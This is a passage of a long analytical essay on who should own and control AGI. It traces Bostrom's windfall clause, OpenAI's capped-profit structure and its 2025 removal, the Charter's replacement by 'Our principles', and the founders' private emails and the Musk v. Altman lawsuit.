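Ordinary investors would place little value on the light cone because they prefer to get their money soon. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a payment of 10^21 dollars due in 5,000 years is worth about 25 cents today, and light crosses only a twentieth of our galaxy in that time. Bostrom's total is so large because he counts future lives at close to full value, a moral position that stock prices don't reflect. A company also couldn't collect the happiness of 10^23 people as revenue, although it could decide whether those people ever exist.

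The last condition is that nothing forces the winner to share. It would fail if a government taxed the company or took it over, or if the company bound itself in advance to give the proceeds away. Altman took a firm position only on this condition. He hedged about whether OpenAI could capture the value, but he was "for sure" against leaving it with one group of investors.

### A limit on investors or an ambition to own

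In the full remark, Altman argues for restraint. The more AGI might be worth, the worse it would be for one company's investors to have an unlimited claim on it. Emphasizing AGI's potential value is also useful to him when raising money, but in the second sentence he opposes letting investors have all of that value.

Somebody who hears only the first sentence could easily take it for an ambition to own the universe, and the wording offers some support for this. "We" means OpenAI, and "and we tried" makes capturing the value sound like something OpenAI could choose to do. Altman also ruled out only investors as owners. Under the 2019 arrangement, whatever investors did not receive would belong to OpenAI's nonprofit, which had a duty to benefit humanity, but its small board would decide what this meant. Altman's objection to investors owning the future could be sincere even if he wanted OpenAI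 to be in charge of it.

Critics of the restructuring have mostly used the remark differently. After quoting both sentences, Lovely adds, "I guess Altman is okay with that now?" Lovely is accusing Altman of giving up a principle, which makes sense only if Altman meant what he said about investors in 2019. That charge is easier to support from Altman's words than the charge that he wanted to own everything all along.

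His later public statements fit the more generous reading, though they were easy for him to make. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he warned that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI and leave everybody else without a say. Almost anyone would count OpenAI among those companies.

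The best evidence that Altman takes the light cone literally is a report by Amir Efrati in The Information. Efrati wrote it when OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, the head of Instacart, to manage its business, which left Altman freer to pursue superintelligence. A person who had heard Altman speak about superintelligence told Efrati that he wanted it to help people solve basic problems in energy and physics, settle other planets and eventually reach other star systems. The person said Altman had even talked at OpenAI about colonising the light cone.

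This is one unnamed person's account, and Efrati gives no exact words. But it fits the best case Altman described publicly in 2023, in which people send probes to the whole universe. Together, the account and his public remarks make it unlikely that the light cone was only a figure of speech for a very large profit. They are much weaker evidence that he wants to own it. Twenty billion galaxies would be two for each of 10 billion people, so people could colonise the light cone without OpenAI, or anyone else, owning more than a small fraction of it.

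## Did OpenAI write the idea into its contracts, and what became of it?

OpenAI wrote a limit on returns into its investors' contracts about two months before Altman said on stage that no single group of investors should own all future value. It gave up the limit in 2025. Bostrom had suggested a similar promise in *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI was founded.

### Bostrom's two proposals

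Bostrom's common good principle says that superintelligence should benefit everyone. He wanted people to commit to it voluntarily and early, so that it could take hold before anyone had much to lose by it. Governments could later turn it into law and treaties. He admitted that the wording was vague and that somebody would eventually have to replace it with requirements outsiders could check.

He also described one such requirement, which he called a windfall clause. Shareholders would keep all of a firm's profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and the firm would promise to give anything above that to humanity, perhaps in equal shares. A firm that earned $5 trillion in a year would give away $4 trillion, or $500 for each of 8 billion people. In 2014 a trillion dollars was a little over 1 percent of what the world produced, and no company had earned close to that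 much, so the promise would cost a firm almost nothing to make. Bostrom thought states could promise something similar, in case one country's economy ever grew to more than, say, 90 percent of the world's.

His colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but were not sure it was legal, since directors have a duty to act in their company's interest. In the summer of 2018 they gave the question to an intern, Cullen O'Keefe. In the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), he said he had not found it particularly hard. American courts give directors a lot of freedom to donate to charity, and they judge a promise by its expected cost when it was made, not by how things turn out.

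O'Keefe's research led to *The Windfall Clause*, which exists as a short paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) and a full report by O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020). They replaced Bostrom's single ceiling with brackets, like those of an income tax. In their illustration, a firm gives away:

- nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product (the output of the whole world economy)
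- 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of gross world product
- 20 percent of any profits between 1 and 10 percent
- 50 percent of anything above that

Suppose a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits. Under Bostrom's version, it would owe $4 trillion, and shareholders would gain nothing from profit beyond the first trillion, so they would have a reason to hide it or not bother earning it. The brackets use lower rates so that shareholders always gain from earning more.

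The short paper also estimates the promise's expected cost to a firm at the time it signs. If the firm has a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits by 2060, and would then owe the same sum every year, that cost is about $650 million in present money. This is only 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

### Did OpenAI get the idea from Bostrom?

It is fairly clear how the common good principle reached OpenAI. In January 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles, the last of which is Bostrom's in slightly different words. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* lists Hassabis and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. OpenAI published its Charter the following year.

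The evidence linking the windfall clause to OpenAI's limit on profits is weaker. O'Keefe confirmed that the phrase comes from Bostrom's book. He was working at OpenAI by the time the full report came out, and OpenAI was one of the report's funders. But OpenAI had announced its limit in March 2019, before either version of *The Windfall Clause* appeared, and the announcement mentions neither Bostrom nor a windfall clause. The two groups knew each other, so OpenAI could have borrowed the idea, but the documents don't establish a direct link, and it could also have arrived at something similar while trying to raise money without becoming an ordinary company.

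### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 to explain how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is less demanding than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so a machine could meet it and still leave people with plenty to invent.

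OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefited everyone. It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also said it would use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all and avoid helping anyone "unduly concentrate power".

OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that companies close to AGI would compete so hard that nobody had time for safety.

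The promise to help the leader makes sense if OpenAI believed in something like Bostrom's single winner. When second place is worth nothing, a company that is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners, and the promise removes that reason. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, so if it wanted to keep racing, it could always find fault with the rival's values.

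### The cap on profits

The Charter could have remained a statement of good intentions. In March 2019, however, OpenAI (2019) announced a company called OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees all had to sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns, even if this cost them their whole stake. OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than it expected to raise as a nonprofit. The main terms were:

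- Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in.
- Later investors would negotiate their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower.
- The original nonprofit would own everything above the caps, and its board would control the company.
- Only board members without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The first investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. Microsoft invested that July, after the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that it would be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. The Charter's definition of AGI therefore mattered commercially, because OpenAI could license a very useful system to Microsoft, but AGI itself would stay with the nonprofit.

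TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who puts in $10 million and can receive at most $1 billion under the cap. Whether this limit matters depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the $10 million buys a claim to 1 percent of whatever OpenAI is eventually worth, and later funding rounds do not shrink this share.

| Value OpenAI creates for its owners | Investor's return without a cap | Investor's return with the cap | Investor's share with the cap |
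|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 1 percent |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 percent |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 0.01 percent |

The cap makes no difference up to $100 billion, but at $10 trillion it moves $99 billion from this one investor to the nonprofit. An investor who believed Altman about the light cone therefore gave up nearly all of their expected return by agreeing to the cap, while one who expected OpenAI to become only a very good technology company gave up almost nothing.

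OpenAI seems to have expected the cap to matter. It wrote in the announcement that, if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and employees.

The operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company went further, telling investors that they might lose all their money, that the company might never make a profit, and that they would be wise to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also warned that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Lawyers often write warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, but very few warn that money might stop mattering. A return of 100 times might buy little that people didn't already have if AGI made almost everything cheap, but it could be worth more than ever if the owners of AGI controlled land, energy and computing power.

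In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman gave another reason for the cap. He argued that limiting returns would give the company less incentive to try to "capture value without bound" and release something catastrophically dangerous in the process. He also wrote that the nonprofit could cancel what the company owed its shareholders if safety required it. The cap was therefore meant to affect how OpenAI behaved while developing AGI, as well as who got the money afterwards.

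### Where the cap fell short

A windfall clause depends on how large a firm's profits are compared with the world economy, while OpenAI's cap depended on how much each investor had put in and when. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a 2025 forum post, points out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached the cap by the time the company was valued at $300 billion. OpenAI was still losing money then, so it would have owed nothing under a windfall clause.

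The same author quotes a 2023 report in The Economist that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise over time. A cap of 100 times the investment that rises by 20 percent a year passes 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty, when a $10 million investment could return up to $38 billion. A cap that grows this fast still limits an investor's return if AGI makes OpenAI enormously rich within a few years, but limits it much less if the money arrives slowly.

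Bostrom's proposal and OpenAI's cap also had the same incentive problem. Investors who had reached their limit would gain nothing more however well the company did, so they might lose interest in it. Altman suggested in 2023 that this could be useful if the next step was dangerous, but it would make it harder to raise the next few billion dollars.

### Why OpenAI wanted a different structure

In late 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and do charitable work in health care, education and science, but would no longer control it.

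OpenAI's main reason for the change was that it needed more money than investors would provide on the old terms. It said in a court filing that all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and staff. Recent investors had insisted on being able to withdraw their money if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reports that OpenAI had two years to do so or potentially have to repay them.

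O'Keefe and colleagues had foreseen this. They worried that investors would prefer firms that had not signed a windfall clause, leaving more public-spirited firms behind. O'Keefe also said that signing would become more expensive every year as the chance of a windfall grew. The same argument applies to keeping a promise, since a cap that cost investors almost nothing in 2019 was costing them real money by 2024. The report also described a more dramatic risk, that a firm with AGI might be powerful enough to defy the courts. OpenAI's investors instead asked for better terms, long before anyone had AGI.

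In April 2025, *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, to stop the plan. Its signatories included ten people who had worked at OpenAI and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. The letter's central argument was that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to pursue it. A better chance of winning the race is therefore not enough to justify a change. OpenAI's structure was always going to put it at some disadvantage, because its founders had designed it to put the mission ahead of profit.

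They also argued that control was worth more to the mission than any payment. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the proceeds on other good causes. The nonprofit might become very rich, but it would no longer have the control it needed to do its job.

The signatories also argued that under the existing structure, the attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to the public. In a public benefit corporation, they said, shareholders could sue directors for neglecting profit, but members of the public could not sue them for neglecting the mission. The signatories noted that Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that the caps and the nonprofit's control kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and they asked what had changed by September 2024.

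OpenAI could reply that these safeguards are useless if it runs out of money and a company without them builds AGI instead. This is a serious argument, and the same one that justified the 2019 structure, but it works only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than its rivals. The signatories thought the main reason to believe this was the nonprofit's legal duty, which OpenAI was proposing to weaken. They also saw no connection between simplifying the shares and removing the nonprofit's control, since a company can have ordinary shares and still answer to a nonprofit.

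OpenAI accepted this last point. On 5 May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It still planned to remove the profit cap.

### One dominant company or many

In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that the cap had suited a world with perhaps "one dominant AGI effort", not one with many. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days had imagined an oracle that would advise scientists and presidents, and had thought only a few trusted people should control AI. OpenAI now wanted to put AI in everyone's hands, which he said would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions.

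Altman's explanation is the clearest evidence that the cap came from the idea of a single winner. Limiting investors' returns was essential if one company could capture nearly all future value, but much less important if competition kept its profits down.

However, the argument does not fully justify removing the cap. If competition keeps OpenAI's profits modest, investors never reach the cap and lose nothing by keeping it. They would only push to remove it if they saw a real chance of earning more than it allowed. By 2025 some of them probably had earned more than that, at least on paper, so the cap was hindering ordinary fundraising as well as limiting a distant windfall. OpenAI could have addressed this problem with a higher cap or with brackets like O'Keefe's.

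Altman's argument also does not address the safety reason he gave in 2023. A company with many close rivals is more tempted to release something dangerous than one far ahead. If a cap on returns reduces that temptation, it is more useful in a crowded race.

### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company.

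Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI is eventually worth. OpenAI negotiated the caps privately, so suppose for illustration that investors and employees could have received at most $600 billion in total, with the rest going to the nonprofit.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
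| $1 trillion | $400 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares if OpenAI is worth less than about $810 billion, and better with the caps if it is worth more. A different total would change that threshold but not the pattern. The Foundation gave up a claim on nearly all of an enormous success in exchange for a solid share of any success. That trade is sensible for an ordinary charity, which can do a great deal of good with $130 billion, but strange for one whose founders set it up in case a company captured most of the world's future wealth.

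A small part of the old idea survives in the Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, the Foundation gets "significant additional equity", and the higher the price, the more it gets. Like a windfall clause, the warrant pays out only after extraordinary success. But OpenAI does not say how many shares the Foundation would get, and investors' returns are no longer capped.

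The Foundation also appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. This gives it strong formal control, but nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. OpenAI has said that within a year of the change, a second director will join the head of its safety committee in serving only the Foundation. Paul Christiano, a current director, doubted in 2014 that a small lead in AI would let one project dominate the world.

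The May announcement only partly satisfied the critics. Not for Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again, because the old company's operating agreement had required it to put the mission and the Charter above everything else, and the directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such duty by default. In the final deal, the attorneys general secured a narrower duty, which requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security.

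Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed the original letter, called the result "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been" in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. The nonprofit had lost its exclusive control of AGI, since Microsoft can sell products that use it through 2032. The Safety and Security Committee, which is supposed to oversee safety across OpenAI, had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff. He still thought the deal could work if the committee hired people and used its powers.

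Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, and that this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI had said it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology" and was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

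### From the Charter to "Our principles"

On 26 April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It covers many of the same topics as the Charter but makes different promises.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | "Our principles" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI should benefit all of humanity, whoever builds it | The same mission, with nothing about helping others to fulfil it |
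| Meaning of AGI | Better than people at most economically valuable work | No definition |
| Power | Avoid uses that unduly concentrate it | Resist concentration, and leave key decisions to democratic processes |
| Duty | Primarily to humanity | No statement of a primary duty |
| Benefits | Use any influence over AGI for the good of all | Give everyone cheap AI; governments may need new economic models |
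| Safety | Do the research that makes AGI safe, and spread it | Continue that research, and help society defend itself |
| Rivals near AGI | Stop competing and assist a safe project | Work with governments and other labs on serious problems before going further |
| Technical lead | Stay at the cutting edge | No separate promise, but a defence of buying huge amounts of computing power |
| Sharing research | Publish most of it for now, and less as risks grow | No promise to publish |
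| Users | No separate promise | Wide freedom, with limits to prevent harm |
| Changes of course | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Principles may change, and OpenAI will explain when, how and why |

The new text takes a stronger position than the Charter against concentrated power. Altman warns that a handful of companies could control superintelligence, and says that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. The Charter said that OpenAI should use its influence well, but not that anyone else should have a vote. Altman wants decisions to be made democratically but gives no procedure for doing so. He does not say which decisions would go to the public, or what OpenAI would do if the public voted to slow it down.

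The biggest loss is the promise to stop and assist. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a "180-degree shift" on competition, which is a little too strong. The Charter already required OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, and Altman still expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve serious safety problems with others before it continues. But pausing to work with others is very different from letting a rival win. Under the Charter, OpenAI might have had to give up its own AGI project, and the new principles contain no such requirement.

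OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the Charter. It was still on the company's website after Altman published the new principles, which do not mention it. The promise to stop and assist therefore still stands as a public statement, but it is no longer backed by the operating agreement that once put it ahead of profit.

It would be hard to apply now in any case. In August 2026, Hassabis told his staff that AGI was close. If he is right, Google DeepMind may already meet the Charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close, or that Google is not "value-aligned". The Charter gives no test for value alignment, and *Not for Private Gain* had asked whether OpenAI considered any of its rivals value-aligned.

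OpenAI's more recent plans rely on the leading labs slowing down together. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate those labs and slow frontier development "when needed". Unlike OpenAI's old promise, which it could have kept alone, a coordinated slowdown would require governments and competitors to agree, but it would not require OpenAI to trust one rival with AGI.

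The same plan brings OpenAI closer to Good's intelligence explosion than the Charter did. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and think such systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They keep Good's proviso, saying that powerful systems must remain under human control. But they don't want to automate everything, which they think would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they expect people to keep deciding what is worth doing. That expectation is compatible with Good's claim, which was only about invention.

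## What did the founders say in private about who should control AGI?

OpenAI's profit cap settled who would get the money from AGI, but its founders had been arguing in private since 2015 about who should control it. Many of their emails became public after Elon Musk sued the company. *OpenAI email archives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compiles the court exhibits in date order and adds emails that OpenAI released.

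The emails are useful because the founders were not writing to impress the public, but they were trying to persuade one another. In 2015 Altman wanted Musk's money and support, and in 2017 the founders were negotiating over shares and titles. The two sides in the lawsuit later chose much of what the public could read. OpenAI (2024) published its selection as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, to answer Musk's complaint that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit. Some passages are blacked out, so a subject's absence from the emails is weak evidence that the founders didn't discuss it.

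### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". In his proposal, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

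Like Bostrom before him, Altman started from the likelihood that somebody would build AGI. But he moved on to who should build it first, and gave no reason for distrusting Google.

With Musk he may not have needed one. Musk later told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then his close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Page once called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, according to a New York Times account that a reader quotes below the compilation. So Musk feared an owner who might not mind if machines replaced people, as well as one who might become too powerful. Neither man mentioned in this exchange that a second project might make Google move faster.

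On 24 June, Altman proposed to Musk that their group create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The person running the research would probably not be one of the five, and the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

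This plan would have kept AGI away from Google's shareholders by giving it to five wealthy men from the technology industry. If the foundation had to choose whether to offer AGI to every government, a few or none, it would not be obvious which choice was best for the world, so the five would have decided. Altman described no way for anyone else to overrule or replace them, though he was sketching an idea in an email and may have meant to add one later. By November he was planning a board on which he, Musk and Ilya Sutskever would elect two outsiders. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

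In December, Altman drafted an opening for OpenAI's public announcement that said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". This did not directly contradict the June plan, since a small board can share a technology widely. But the draft did not mention that a few people would still decide what to share and when.

OpenAI's founders also understood "open" more narrowly than many outsiders did. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that publishing AI research could make the world less safe. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered, "Yup".

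The founders made some of this public. In March 2016, Greg Brockman prepared an answer for Wired saying that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He did not mention recruitment, the less flattering reason, which appears only in the private email.

### A counterweight that wanted to be ahead

In February 2016, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier, he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was probably above 10 percent. Two months later, he gave an aide a reply for a journalist, which said that the power of AI must be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person" and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI.

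In his answer for Wired, Brockman argued that distributing AI would make it safe because, if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, the rest could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if nobody is far ahead, but by 2017 OpenAI wanted a large lead. In July, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. He thought that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

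An overwhelming lead in chips would have left other AI companies much less able to keep OpenAI in check, though it would have fallen short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, since governments would still have had armies and courts. Brockman seems to have expected governments to become involved eventually. In the same month he set out a path in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company, and finally a "government project", with question marks in place of a date.

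Sutskever believed OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, but that was still far more than it could expect to raise from donations. That summer, Musk and the others agreed to set up a for-profit company, and then had to decide who would run it.

### "An AGI dictatorship"

Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, met Brockman and Sutskever at the end of August 2017 and sent Musk notes on what they wanted. They were willing to give him nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Power over the company had to be distributed after the first two or three years, whatever had happened to its founders by then. They also wondered about an emergency rule that would let a broader board overrule Musk if everyone else disagreed with him.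 Musk found the notes "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage Brockman and Sutskever to start their own company.

The talks continued anyway. According to messages between Brockman and Zilis, Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares. On 13 September he sent Sutskever a plan for a board on which Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats between them and Musk would have the right to fill four. With that majority he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 members, or to 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would be only a quarter of the total.

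One of Musk's own rules made that growth uncertain. Nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing members agreed, so any two members could keep a newcomer out. With four loyal directors on a board of seven, Musk could have blocked every new member and kept his majority for as long as he liked. He may not have intended to, and he said he did not expect to fill his seats immediately, but the founders would have had to trust him not to do it.

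Sutskever and Brockman raised this problem on 20 September in an email to Musk and Altman titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and thought it made no sense to guard against that by creating a company in which Musk could do the same.

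They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and wrote that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they credited him with having "stood his ground" on long-term control of AGI when they themselves were ready to ignore the issue.

The two leaders criticized themselves for letting the prospect of making money in two or three years guide their decisions, and for not seriously considering what success would mean, "because it seemed so hubristic". They compared this with AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI. The two had helped found a laboratory to build AGI almost two years earlier, and were only beginning to think through what it would mean for one man to own it.

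Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others had firmly committed to stay. The email had expressed a conviction that a better structure was possible but had not proposed one, and the immediate result was that OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He also told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, and he took ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

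By January 2018, Musk thought that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed attaching it to Tesla, his car company. This would have given OpenAI a much larger budget, but it would also have put Musk in charge and made OpenAI another AI lab owned by a company with shareholders. Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI instead and trying to keep it a nonprofit. He also reminded Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". This is the only place in these emails where anyone puts Good's condition about controlling the machine ahead of who owns it.

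Musk left the board in February. In March, Zilis told him that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested. The cap for the first investors was eventually set at 100 times.

Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual. OpenAI's nonprofit board tested both views in November 2023, when it fired Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* notes that the board that removed him was replaced. Musk was right on that occasion, because the board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive but could not enforce the decision against staff who were free to leave. This might change if AGI one day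 did the work of the staff.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit reached a federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business behind his back. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he asked the court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation and remove both men from their jobs. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft, which he accused of helping them, to give up as much as $180 billion.

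On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors unanimously found for OpenAI because Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not decide whether Microsoft had played a part, or consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by hiring away its employees for a rival business. The jury was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it.

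The emails help explain why the deadline for suing was a problem for Musk. OpenAI's founders argued that he had known about their plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Zilis had told him about the capped investment in 2018. In March 2019, Altman sent him a draft of the announcement of the new company, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. He did not sue until 2024. He could reply that the nonprofit still controlled the company in 2019 and that the real betrayal came later. In October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion, he wrote to Altman that it was "a bait and switch".

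Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. The jury decided the case on timing, so the verdict does not establish which side was more faithful to the 2015 plans.

The case also made public an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces. Altman wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. He wrote that releasing it before the company Stability or anyone else did so would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

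Many chief executives try to hinder new competitors, so the email is weak evidence that Altman wanted to control AGI. But it does show that a company can limit the number of its rivals by giving technology away. Anyone who downloaded the model would have benefited, while OpenAI would have faced fewer companies able to challenge its more powerful models.

### DeepMind's talks with Google

While OpenAI's founders worried about a dictatorship run by Hassabis, he and his co-founders were trying to limit Google's control. When they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise that it would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee the technology. In his account of the two companies, Hodson describes a further agreement that the board would control AGI if DeepMind ever built it.

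The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence, in talks known as Project Mario. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had wanted, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google did not agree, and in April 2021 Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

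DeepMind's founders thus had much the same worry that Altman expressed in his first email to Musk, and they wanted a similar remedy. But they were in a weaker position to get it, because they had already sold the company and were asking its owner to give up something potentially worth trillions of dollars. OpenAI's founders could write their rules before they had investors.

DeepMind's side has no comparable collection of emails, because Google and DeepMind's founders never fought each other in court. Sebastian Mallaby wrote *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his biography of Hassabis, after more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. A biographer with that much access can learn things no outsider could, but he hears them as Hassabis remembers and explains them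 years later, whereas the "Honest Thoughts" email was written at the time.

### The "ring of power"

At 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It bounced off and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and the authorities later said hatred of AI had motivated the attack. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that somebody also fired a gun at the house within three days.

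Altman responded to the first attack with a personal blog post, in which he connected the attack with a critical New Yorker profile. He called the profile "incendiary" but soon withdrew the word. According to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, the profile drew on years of reporting and conversations with more than 100 people. Altman was therefore writing shortly after a frightening night and in answer to accusations about his character.

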